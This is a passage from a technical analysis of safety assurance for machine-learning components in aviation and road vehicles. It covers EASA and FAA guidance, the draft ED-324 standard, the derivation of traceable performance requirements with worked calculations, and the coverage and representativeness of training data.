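With a VC dimension of 1 million, 1 million examples and δ of 1%, ε comes to about 0.83. The applicant could then promise only that the error rate in operation will be within 83 percentage points of the training error rate. With 100 million examples, ε is still 0.23, which is useless for a system that may fail in 1% of images. EASA concedes that these limits are often too loose for large models such as neural networks unless there is an unreasonable amount of data. Until better limits exist, it suggests that applicants use a large test set to calculate ones that do not depend on the model's complexity. The formula also assumes that the training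 examples are a fair sample of what the aircraft will encounter, so it can't make up for a missing ODD parameter.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA gives developers only limited guidance on deriving the constituent's ODD from the operational domain, and the neural networks from that ODD, while keeping all three traceable to one another. DA-03 requires the trace from operational domain to ODD, but developers still have to work out how to turn a condition such as "visibility of 5 km" into decisions about a network.

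### From guidance to rules

The *Concept Paper* is not binding, but EASA can apply its objectives to an individual project through special conditions and documents that record how the applicant will satisfy the agency.

EASA uses two scales to decide whether it will consider a project. The first is the assurance level, from A to E. In Issue 2, EASA initially excludes supervised learning from constituents with items at Levels A or B, and limits unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled training data, to Level D. The second is the AI level, which describes how much authority people give the system. At AI Level 1, the system assists a person who makes the decisions. At AI Level 2, it can act by itself while a person oversees it and can override it. At AI Level 3, it has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely or not at all. Issue 2 covers only AI Levels 1 and 2, and EASA does not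 accept models that keep learning in service.

EASA took its first step towards binding rules on 10 November 2025, with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA presents it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal stays within AI Levels 1 and 2 and covers both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The main change is therefore in legal status. The proposal is generic, and a later one is to apply it to particular areas of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them.

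The technical changes are in the proposed third issue of the *Concept Paper*, which EASA published on 3 June 2026 and opened for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) says it adds AI Level 3, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It keeps the W-shaped process and learning assurance. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, describes a parallel form of assurance for knowledge-based systems and cautious acceptance of off-the-shelf models, including large language models, under strict limits on criticality.

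The most interesting change for traceability is that EASA, in mefby's account, now calls the operational domain and the ODD a "proxy" for tracing behaviour to requirements. An assessor who cannot find the rule behind an output can at least establish that the output occurred in conditions the developer had declared. This is useful after an incident, but the proxy is weak because a network can be wrong in ordinary conditions. The mute branch in the speed warning, for example, would have operated well within any declared domain.

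mefby also describes a new "net safety benefit". If an applicant demonstrates that an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the required assurance level by one. It would not do so for the most catastrophic failure conditions, and a dedicated board would decide. Conventional certification considers what happens when equipment fails and gives no such credit. The proposal would make some projects easier to approve, though it would reduce the rigour of development on the strength of a forecast about operations.

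### The draft standard

Companies normally show compliance by following an industry standard that both European and American regulators accept, such as DO-178C. ED-324 / ARP6983 is meant to be that standard for machine learning. It uses the same W-shaped process, ML constituent and concept of learning assurance as EASA's guidance. Its first issue covers supervised learning done offline, before deployment, and developers can't use it if the safety assessment calls for anything above Level C. It doesn't cover security or human factors.

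For airborne equipment, that ceiling matches the one in Issue 2 of EASA's guidance, but for air traffic management the two differ. The committee's draft covers software up to assurance level 2, on a scale where 1 is the most demanding, while EASA's guidance excludes both levels 1 and 2. A developer of level 2 ground software could therefore follow the standard and still have a product that EASA would not initially accept.

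*Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) sets out the process at the core of the draft and compares the draft's objectives with those in seven other documents, including EASA's guidance at the time, AVSI's report and AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments. Only three of the documents covered more than half of the draft's objectives. Because the comparison measured the documents against the committee's own list, it shows how much they differ but gives little evidence about which of them is right.

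Agreement has been slow. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. In June, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety applications, gave the end of the year as the new date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft in late October 2026, with a target of 31 December. The supporting information and worked use cases are planned for June 2027, so early users may have to interpret the standard without them.

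The delay matters to EASA, which wants the standard ready in time for the rules it is writing under the AI Act. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will recognise the standard only if it continues to apply to both aircraft and air traffic management, keeps its full technical scope, and reflects a wide range of industry practice.

### Process or product

The FAA has a more basic concern, that the draft emphasizes the development process and puts too little emphasis on evaluating the model that will be used in flight.

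EASA wrote general guidance before approving applications, whereas the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* starts from individual projects and existing rules, and adds new methods only where those rules are clearly inadequate. It recommends beginning with low-criticality functions. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which does not change after training, from "learning" AI, which does, and limits initial approvals to learned AI.

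In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. It expects applicants to write requirements for each and then show that the deployed system complies. EASA's guidance already contains close equivalents of all six.

| FAA characteristic | Meaning | Closest EASA objective |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the model's outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Performance on the test set (LM-09) |
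| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Tests against requirements and outside the ODD (LM-10, LM-13) |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | Limits on the error in operation (LM-04, LM-14) |
| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | The probability attached to those limits (LM-04) |
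| Sensitivity | Change in output when the input changes slightly | Stability of the trained model (LM-12) |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Verification of the data (DM-07) |

The FAA defines unintended behaviour more narrowly than engineers do for conventional software. Its definition covers outputs for inputs from outside the ODD. If a network had the equivalent of a mute branch and failed on a rare but valid input, the failure would show up only as a small increase in the expected error.

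At a technical exchange with the FAA in August 2025, the committee argued that its draft was performance-based because safety in machine learning means performance at set thresholds with an accepted level of error. Engineers set requirements for performance and data quality at system level, and the process limits development errors and unintended behaviour. The committee also pointed to the safeguards: a hazard assessment comes first, nothing above Level C qualifies, and the objectives become stricter as the effect of a failure becomes more severe.

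The committee's strongest argument is that test results depend on how the team obtained them. Suppose the runway team takes thousands of frames from each video of an approach and splits them at random between the training and test sets. Almost identical frames end up in both, and the network might score 99.5% mostly because it has already seen those runways. An assessor with only the model and the score could not detect this, but a record of how the team split the data would reveal it. Even the FAA's list includes data completeness, which is a property of the data and not of the deployed model.

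The FAA is right that a team can follow every step, keep perfect records and still produce a mediocre network. Only measurements of the network will show how good it is, and the system's safety assessment needs those measurements.

In practice, a regulator will want both kinds of evidence, and the disagreement matters most when one kind is missing. A company that buys a finished model may never see how the supplier trained it. EASA's guidance allows the buyer to take credit for the supplier's documentation, but if that documentation is insufficient, the buyer has to meet the learning objectives itself, which it could hardly do without the training data. An authority that put more emphasis on the deployed model could accept extensive independent tests instead. Neither position restores the link from requirement to weights, but the FAA's at least links each requirement to a measured property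 of the model.

### Recommended Cruise Level

Collins Aerospace has taken one network through part of the FAA's process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. The usual algorithm needs a lot of computation, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. The function is at Level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its recommendations. Collins and the FAA chose a low-risk case so that they could work out what evidence to use.

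Collins began with a white paper describing the network's architecture, intended use and ODD, how the company had collected and prepared the data, and the training procedure and tools. The paper also gave test results to show that the model met its accuracy and reliability requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, a document the FAA uses to settle questions that existing rules do not answer. The agreement applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment. The assurance requirements applied in full to the network, even though it was only one component of a larger program.

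Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms if applicants supply enough data. Cofer works for Collins, and the paper documents an agreement on how to show compliance, which comes before product approval. The white paper is still informative about the dispute because it combines an account of the process with measurements of the model.

The case avoids the hardest problems because the missing low-level requirements do not matter at Level D, and because the network replaces an existing algorithm that engineers can check it against. The surrogates also have such a reference, but pedestrian and runway detection do not. The agreement is a precedent for compressing a known function in an advisory role, but a much weaker one for perception at Level C.

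EASA expected its own first approvals at about the same time. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported that the agency had a framework for certifying an AI Level 1 system in 2025, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois described the likely candidates as systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection. But when EASA (2026) listed its recent AI work for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, it included guidance, research and the rule proposal, but no approved system. This is only indirect evidence of a delay, because a policy summary need not include individual products.

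### Road vehicles

The car industry, by contrast, splits the problem between two standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. A detector that misses a person in a wheelchair may not have malfunctioned in this sense, since the hardware works and the software computes what its weights specify. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards from systems that work as built but are inadequate for the situation, for example because their sensors or algorithms perform poorly in certain conditions. EASA's definition of learning assurance combines both concerns in one process, which requires corrected errors as well as sufficient performance, generalisation and robustness.

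ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, supplements the other two standards with guidance for AI in vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard requires. ISO published it in 2024, while aviation's equivalent is still a draft.

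## Writing safety requirements for a learned component

EASA asks applicants to write requirements for each machine-learning constituent, but its guidance does not explain how to turn a limit on dangerous failures into a performance figure for a network. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes this gap for aviation and proposes a way to fill it. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for a car that keeps itself centred in its lane on a US highway. A camera films the road, a network finds the lane markings in each frame, and a tracker uses them to estimate the car's distance from the centre of the lane.

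Shahbeigi and colleagues begin with a requirement that an engineer might write for conventional software: whenever lane markings are visible, the detector must pass the positions it has detected to the tracker. Their wording follows the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), a set of sentence patterns for making requirements less ambiguous.

A tester could not decide whether a network meets this requirement. "Visible" might mean visible to a driver or visible in the camera image, and a low sun can hide a worn line from the camera when the driver still sees it. A detector that places a line two metres from its real position arguably complies, because it outputs the position it detected, and so does a detector that finds nothing, because it has no position to output. On a stricter reading, the detector must give the right position in every frame, which no network will do.

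The speed warning was easier because its requirement contained a number and its code treated every reading above 344 knots the same way. A tester could therefore learn a lot from three readings, whereas a network's success on one image is weak evidence that it will succeed on the next.

### A longer template

Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a template with more elements. In the examples below, the values 0.66 m and 143 frames come from their case study, and the others are invented.

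| Element | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the ODD where the requirement applies | Dry highway in daylight |
| Condition | What must be true at the time | A lane marking is in view |
| Metric | What testers measure | Distance between the detected and real positions |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | Which values are acceptable | At most 0.66 m |
| Number of inputs | The run of frames over which testers judge the component | Never exceeded for more than 143 frames in a row |
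| Probability of failure | How often the component may break the limit | Less than once in a million hours |
| Confidence | How sure testers must be | 95% |

Pai argues that a network whose weights never change can have a failure probability because its inputs vary, although it makes the same mistake every time it receives the same image. If Pr(x) is the probability that input x occurs in operation, the failure probability is the sum of Pr(x) over all the inputs that the network gets wrong. This departs from aviation practice, where engineers give failure probabilities to hardware and assurance levels to software. Pai expects regulators to require both for learned components.

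The definition is also why the requirement has to include the context. A network that makes most of its mistakes in rain will have a higher failure probability in Seattle than in Phoenix, even with the same weights. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) gives a similar example of automatic braking, where the braking logic is deterministic but the pedestrian detector can fail when clothing, lighting or weather changes.

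Confidence, or how sure testers must be about a component's failure probability, is easy to confuse with the failure probability itself. A network that misses a quarter of all lane markings still has about a 6% chance of getting ten test images right, so ten successes are weak evidence of its true miss rate. Testers need to know the required confidence before they can work out how many images to use. Shahbeigi and colleagues include confidence in their template but leave its details to later work.

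Other researchers have run into the limits of EARS. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, took 20 published descriptions of models and data sets and tried to rewrite the relevant sentences as requirements. EARS could express between 37% and 79% of this material, depending on the document. It allows only the verb "shall", so a description of a data set as "believed to be more representative" loses its uncertainty when rewritten. Peng and colleagues also had trouble recording known limitations, such as that an algorithm for detecting changes in satellite images is sometimes wrong. They could capture everything with Volere, a longer form with fields for assumptions, risks and open issues, although much of the material was recorded as supporting facts instead of requirements.

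The York template extends the one in FRET, a NASA tool that translates structured English into logical formulas. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) added a probability field to FRET in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, so Shahbeigi and colleagues' description of the tool as designed for deterministic components is no longer quite accurate. An engineer can now write that, in take-off mode, the component shall detect any incursion at the next time step with probability above 0.99.

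The position of the probability in that sentence affects what the requirement rules out. Suppose incursions happen in one take-off in a thousand, and the engineer requires the whole statement "if there is an incursion, the component detects it" to hold with probability above 0.99. A detector that never works would pass, because the statement is trivially true in the other 999 take-offs. Mavridou and colleagues avoid this by applying the probability only to the response. Their extended language still has no field for confidence.

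### Requirements on the component and on the model

A requirement on the component states what it must do in the car, for example how far a detected marking may be from the real one and for how long. The people who train the network need something they can measure on a data set, so Shahbeigi and colleagues write a second set of requirements for the model, using standard metrics.

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 frames in a test set contain a lane marking. The network finds 850 of these markings and also reports a marking in 10 of the 100 empty frames. Its recall, the share of real markings it finds, is 850/900, or 94.4%. Its precision, the share of its detections that are real, is 850/860, or 98.8%. Its accuracy, the share of all frames it gets right, is 940/1,000, or 94%.

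None of these metrics depends on the order of the frames. If the network's 60 errors are scattered over an hour of driving, the tracker can probably bridge each one, but if they all come in a row, the car may drift out of its lane. The metrics also treat errors of the same type alike, although Shahbeigi and colleagues consider a false marking more dangerous when it is closer to the car than the real one than when it is further away. A model can therefore score very well while the component that contains it fails its safety requirements, so the link between the model's requirements and the component's needs an argument.

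### The lane-centring case

The car in the case study is 1.8 m wide and travels at a constant 31 m/s (about 70 mph) in a lane 3.7 m wide. Overtaking is out of scope. Shahbeigi and colleagues derive requirements at four levels.

| Level | Requirements |
|---|---|
| System | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The error in the car's estimated sideways position may be above 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row, and the probability of breaking this limit is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour; the tracker does not extrapolate from old detections for more than 0.94 seconds |
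| Component | Detected markings stay within the same 0.66 m tolerance; the detector ignores marks shorter than 30 cm, such as debris; it reliably finds the markings that matter for safety; it goes fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889; recall above 0.910; precision above 0.995; average squared position error below 0.66 |

The limits of 94 frames and 0.94 seconds imply that the camera takes 100 frames per second. The 143 frames therefore last 1.43 seconds, and the car travels about 44 m in that time.

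Shahbeigi and colleagues also publish a trace table. It links every model requirement to at least one component requirement and every component requirement to the levels above, so a reviewer who looked only for missing links would find none. Each link includes a reference to the paragraph that justifies it.

### Checking the numbers

The full derivations are to follow in later work, but a reader can reconstruct many of the figures. The reconstruction below may differ at some points from Shahbeigi and colleagues' reasoning.

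They first divide the 10⁻⁸ among the parts of the car, citing *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving* (Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues, 2023). That paper counted disengagements of self-driving test vehicles in California, when the driver took over or the system gave up control. Of 2,629 disengagements, 1,229 involved perception, and 157 of those involved lane detection. Perception's share of 10⁻⁸ is therefore 4.7 × 10⁻⁹, the figure in the perception requirement. Lane detection's share is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which appears later in the derivation.

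This is a weak basis for a safety budget. The test vehicles belonged to several companies and had different designs, and the method gives the largest allowance to whatever failed most often. Richter and colleagues offered their figures only as a starting point.

The next step is to find how often the network may be wrong in a single frame. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors tend to persist, and use a growth factor of 1.05 per frame to represent this. They require the cumulative failure probability over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and arrive at a limit of 0.027 per frame. This formula reproduces their result, with p as the probability of an error in the first frame:

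p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = p¹⁴³ × 1.05<sup>143 × 142 / 2</sup> ≤ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

Each factor should be the probability that the next frame is also wrong. But with p at 0.027, the factors exceed 1 after about 75 frames and the last is about 27, so these factors are not probabilities, and neither is their product. The mistake makes the limit stricter than it would be with the factors capped at 1, which would give a limit of about 0.24.

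The result also depends heavily on the growth factor, for which Shahbeigi and colleagues give no source. The limit would be 0.053 with a factor of 1.04 and 0.014 with a factor of 1.06. If errors in different frames were independent, the factor would be 1 and the limit would be 0.86.

The units are also a problem. The 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ appears to be a rate per hour, but the formula applies it to a single run of 143 frames. An hour of driving contains about 2,500 non-overlapping runs of that length.

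For the limit of 94 frames without a detection, Shahbeigi and colleagues obtain a maximum per-frame probability of 0.798 from p⁹⁴ ≤ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. This calculation treats the frames as independent, although they assume persistent errors elsewhere in the same derivation. Independence is implausible at 100 frames per second, because the car moves only 31 cm between frames and a worn marking looks almost the same in the next image. With the growth factor of 1.05, the maximum for 94 frames would be 0.083, about a tenth of the published figure.

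The derived error limit of 0.027 would require an accuracy of at least 0.973. The requirement is only 0.889, which permits an error rate of 0.111, about four times the limit. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they balanced the calculated value against offline test results and protective features elsewhere in the design. This may be reasonable, since the tracker can bridge short gaps, but they do not calculate how much risk the tracker removes, so the factor of four is a judgement.

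The recall and precision requirements make the accuracy requirement redundant, because any model with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 has an accuracy of at least 0.906. Such a model still might not meet the limit of 0.027, because if every frame contains a marking, as most frames on a highway should, the model could be wrong in about 9% of them.

The position requirement has a simpler flaw. Shahbeigi and colleagues limit the average squared error to 0.66 m, to match the position tolerance, but a squared distance is in square metres. A detector that is off by 0.8 m in every frame has an average squared error of 0.64 m² and passes, although it is always outside the tolerance. The average can also hide large errors, as with the runway outline. Over 10,000 frames, a run of 200 frames with an error of 2 m would add only 0.08 m² to the average, even though the run is longer than the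 143 frames allowed.

A complete trace table can therefore contain some links that rest on judgement and others whose arithmetic is wrong. In the speed warning, a reviewer could find a wrong link by comparing 354 with 344. Here the reviewer has to rebuild a probability model, which is possible only because Shahbeigi and colleagues published their assumptions and gave a reason for each link.

Shahbeigi and colleagues also say that probabilities do not cover every failure. If the network always fails on a particular kind of road surface, a low average error rate does not protect a car driving on it. They say that developers must eliminate such failures, and must repeat the safety process if validation reveals a reproducible one. That rule needs a further criterion, because anyone can reproduce any error of a fixed network by showing it the same image again.

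### Covering the operating conditions

The template includes a context element, so a team has to decide how many contexts it needs. Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the ODD into partial operational domains. They start with one, such as a highway in sunshine, and write the performance requirements for it. They then change one attribute at a time, for example from sun to rain, until the partial domains together cover every attribute of the ODD that could affect the network. These attributes would include road-surface quality but might not include air temperature. The team records the attributes it leaves out so that a reviewer can challenge the omissions.

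In this approach, robustness means meeting the performance requirements in every partial domain. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025), by some of the same researchers, starts from the ways a camera image can degrade and combines them into situations to find the limits within which perception must stay safe. A team that varies one attribute at a time can still miss combinations, such as a worn surface in rain, that EASA's check on pairs of parameters would catch.

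### From a safety target to 12 images

Pai's example is a system that alerts pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Because the pilots are also looking for the signs, a malfunction of the alert is only a minor failure condition, with an allowed rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai divides this rate among the parts of the system, allows for two signs per flight, and gives the sign detector a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

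At 30 knots, with three seconds for the pilot to react, the aircraft needs about 66 m to stop. The system has to detect signs from up to 85 m away, which leaves a little over a second for detection. In that time the network processes 12 images, and a simple program confirms the sign if the network has found it in at least six. The component consists of the network and this program, so its requirements differ from the model requirements, which apply only to the network.

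The component misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more images. If the network misses a sign in one image with probability p, and the images are independent, then

P(missed sign) = C(12, 7) p⁷(1 − p)⁵ + C(12, 8) p⁸(1 − p)⁴ + … + p¹²

where C(12, 7) is the number of ways to choose seven images out of 12. This reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which corresponds to a recall of 0.9. A network that misses one image in ten would then give a component that misses about one sign in 20,000.

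But the images are no more independent than those from the car. If they were so alike that the network either found the sign in all 12 or missed it in all 12, the component would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are correlated but says the assumption is used only to set the requirements. Testers must verify the component on realistic sequences, without assuming independence.

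This answer works only if the requirement on the whole component still applies, and Pai keeps it alongside the requirement for single images. The figure of 0.1 is a useful target for the people training the network, but meeting it does not show that the component meets its safety target. Pai's analysis also leaves out false alarms and, as Pai notes, this makes the current requirements too optimistic.

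*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) suggests how engineers could start from accidents instead. It builds on a model of how malfunctions in a self-driving car and hazards on the road together lead to accidents. Engineers can use that model to derive how reliable each function must be. In the lane-centring case, they could use such a model to calculate whether an accuracy of 0.889 is enough, rather than relying on judgement, if they had data on how often the hazards occur.

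### Human vision as the standard

Some requirements do not need an accident rate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the network's either.

To find out which changes people tolerate, Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 participants pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each contained a car. Some pictures were unaltered, and others had added frost, blur, noise or one of five other alterations. The researchers scored each alteration from 0 to 1 according to how much it degraded the picture's visible quality, and looked for the score at which people's accuracy fell significantly. For frost, this was 0.84. The resulting requirement is that a network's accuracy must not fall when frost alters an image by a score of up to 0.84. A second type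 of requirement compares the network's answers before and after the change, so testers can check it without labelled images.

Hu and colleagues then tested ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, with added noise. Its accuracy fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61 points. They required 95% confidence that accuracy had not fallen, so ResNet50 failed. Even a network that performed equally well on noisy and clean images would fail this test 95% of the time, because it would have to score clearly higher on the noisy images to pass. An engineer would probably want to specify a small acceptable loss.

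The requirement is also lenient because it compares the network's accuracy on altered images only with its own accuracy on the originals. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a network passes after getting a third of the original images and a third of the altered ones right. A project would therefore need a separate requirement for accuracy on clean images. The thresholds also apply only to images similar to those used to set them. For the small, low-resolution images of another data set, people tolerated frost only up to 0.61.

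This approach gives "visible" a measurable meaning, which the original lane-marking requirement lacked. It does not show whether the network meets a target such as 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. People also miss things, so an engineer would still have to show that it is safe enough for the network to see as well as a person who glances at a picture for a fifth of a second.

### What the York survey found missing

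Several months before the case study, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveyed the research on such requirements and found few concrete methods for tracing them. One proposal connected six kinds of engineering model in a matrix but did not explain why the connected elements belonged together. Researchers had no agreed definition of robustness and tended to study one aspect of it, such as image noise, without considering the wider operating conditions. Existing frameworks, including York's own AMLAS, gave little detail on how to structure requirements for a learned component or judge whether they were sufficient.

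The case study supplies a structure and a reason for each link, but it is harder to judge whether the lower-level requirements are sufficient. Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend using satisfaction arguments to explain why meeting them is enough to meet the requirement above. For the lane detector, such an argument would have to show that a model with an accuracy of 0.889, working with this particular tracker, keeps the car in its lane often enough.

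Even a well-argued threshold depends on what counts as a correct answer. Shahbeigi and Hawkins call "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept, and the people who label the training and test images each apply their own version of it. Their paper cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. Lane markings are probably easier to label than web pages, but an accuracy of 0.973 measured against inconsistent labels would partly reflect the labellers' habits.

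## Training data as part of the specification

Labels matter this much because they partly take the place of written requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl's scheme replaces low-level requirements with other artefacts, of which only the training data describe what the component should do.

On this view, 50,000 labelled images are 50,000 very narrow requirements, each giving the right output for one input. The comparison has limits. The speed-warning requirement "set the warning flag after two consecutive readings above 344" applies to every flight, while a label applies to only one image. If code violates a low-level requirement, somebody has to fix it, but training only lowers the average loss, so a finished network may still get some of its own training images wrong. Examples can also contradict one another without anyone noticing, for instance if one annotator counts a person on an electric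 scooter as a pedestrian and another does not.

Engineers can still write requirements for the data in the ordinary way. These data requirements differ both from the data and from the ODD.

| Artefact | Invented example for a pedestrian detector | What a reviewer can ask |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | City streets by day and night, in rain, fog and snow | Are these the conditions in which people will drive the car? |
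| Data requirement | At least 200 images of wheelchair users at night, with each box within 5 pixels of the person's outline | Is this enough for the ODD? |
| Data | Image 31,407 and its box | Is the box right, and why is this image in the set? |

Reviewers can object to a data requirement before anyone trains a network, which they couldn't do with the "requirements" in the runway-sign project. But a team can meet every data requirement and still train a poor network.

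### Justifying individual images

Suppose the software must recognise obstacles in urban settings. If the team took pictures only in cities, an engineer could trace every training image to that requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that this would justify nothing, because every image would have the same link. A reviewer could not tell why the data set contains a particular image or whether another kind of image is missing.

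Their domain coverage model divides "urban" into smaller parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Engineers trace each image to the part it shows and each part to the requirement. A reviewer can then find parts that have no images, much as a reviewer could find the speed warning's forgotten Mach limit. Dividing the domain can also expose misunderstandings about, for example, whether a highway inside the city limits is urban. The labels may also need to be divided, for example by position in the image. If every pedestrian in the training images stands near the middle, the network has no examples of pedestrians at the edges.

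Aravantinos and Diehl give a rule for how fine the parts should be. If too many images trace to one part, it is probably too coarse and the links are useless. If too few do, it is probably too fine and the team will never fill all the parts. They leave each project to define "too many" and "too few", and expect a team to decide only after collecting some data.

A weakness of the rule is that a part may be nearly empty because the team collected too little data. A team with three images of wheelchair users could merge them into a general category of pedestrians, and the gap would disappear from the table. Merging needs a reason from the domain, such as two kinds of street looking the same to the camera, rather than a shortage of images.

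### What 50,000 images can cover

The parts usually come from combining attributes. Suppose a team describes its images with the six attributes below. Each percentage is invented and gives the share of images with that attribute's rarest value.

| Attribute | Values | Rarest value |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow | Snow, 2% |
| Light | Day, dusk, night | Dusk, 10% |
| Road | One-way street, two-way street, junction, crossing, roundabout | Roundabout, 4% |
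| Pedestrian | Adult, child, cyclist on foot, wheelchair user | Wheelchair user, 0.5% |
| Visibility | Full, partly hidden, mostly hidden | Mostly hidden, 10% |
| Lens | Clean, dirty | Dirty, 5% |

These give 4 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,440 combinations, but far fewer pairs of values, such as "snow and roundabout". Weather and light make 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, weather and road make 4 × 5 = 20, and all 15 pairs of attributes together make 181.

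*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the coverage of a data set D for combinations of t values as

CC<sub>t</sub>(D) = (combinations of t values that appear in D) / (all valid combinations of t values)

Each image contains 15 pairs, so 20 well-chosen images can cover all 181 pairs but only 1.4% of the full combinations. A figure of "100% coverage" therefore means little without the value of t.

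Spread evenly, 50,000 images would give about 35 for each full combination. Cars that drive around collecting data do not spread them evenly. If the attributes are independent, the team can expect these numbers for the rarest cases:

| Type of combination | Number to cover | Rarest case | Expected images of it in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two values | 181 | Wheelchair user in snow | 5 |
| Three values | 819 | Wheelchair user in snow at a roundabout | 0.2 |
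| All six values | 1,440 | The rarest value of every attribute | 0.0001 |

The team will probably cover every pair, though some with only a handful of images. It will probably miss some combinations of three, and it would need about 500 million images to expect one image of the rarest full combination. Wheelchair users may also go out less in snow, which would make the real numbers lower. To fill such gaps, a team has to search for, stage or simulate particular scenes.

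One argument for stopping at small combinations comes from conventional software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which tests of two-way to four-way combinations could find more than 90% of failures, but notes that a larger combination may be needed to expose a fault. The figure may not carry over to neural networks, because conventional code often fails when particular values lead to a faulty branch, while a network may fail when dim light, a grey coat and a parked van together leave too little contrast.

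Coverage also depends on where the team draws the boundaries between values. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) explains that engineers must first divide continuous quantities into a finite set of values. If a team defines dusk as a two-hour period, its data can cover "dusk" without including any images from the darkest ten minutes. The paper also acknowledges that other researchers have criticised the use of combinatorial coverage for deep learning.

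### Complete and representative data

In aviation, the attributes come from the ODD parameters that the applicant lists and traces under EASA's objective DA-03. The applicant then writes data quality requirements under DA-04. EASA expects these to cover, among other things, the origin, accuracy and resolution of the data, the annotation process, protection against corruption, and the independence of the training, validation and test sets.

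The applicant also writes and reviews the annotation requirements, and checks the labels against the data quality requirements. If an outside company does the labelling, the applicant still sets the quality standard. EASA lists other errors to look for, such as those caused by using one camera in development and another in service, taking all the data from one source, or deleting unusual data points that were correct. Each data set must also be traceable to its source data through every intermediate version.

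Two of the quality requirements, completeness and representativeness, are particularly hard to check. A data set is complete if it covers the whole ODD, and representative if its contents occur in the same proportions as in operation. For completeness, EASA suggests dividing the range of each parameter into intervals and counting the data points in each combination of intervals. As with the six attributes, the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to cover. With ten parameters of five intervals each, 50,000 images could cover at most about 0.5% of them. For representativeness, statistical tests can compare the distribution of a simple quantity, such as altitude or image brightness, with the expected one. EASA warns that such tests may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background.

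The two properties can also conflict. In the example, 250 of the 50,000 images show wheelchair users. If the team adds 5,000 more so that the network learns to recognise them, their share rises from 0.5% to 9.5%, and the average error on the data no longer estimates the average error on the road. EASA's guidance contains a similar conflict. EASA suggests plotting the data in two or three dimensions to look for an even spread, and notes that the team may need to thin out dense clusters. But a cluster may be dense because it shows a common condition, such as clear daytime driving.

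A team could enrich only its training set, then weight the test results by how often each condition occurs in operation. This requires knowing those frequencies, and EASA says that getting reliable information about them is one of the major difficulties in assessing completeness.

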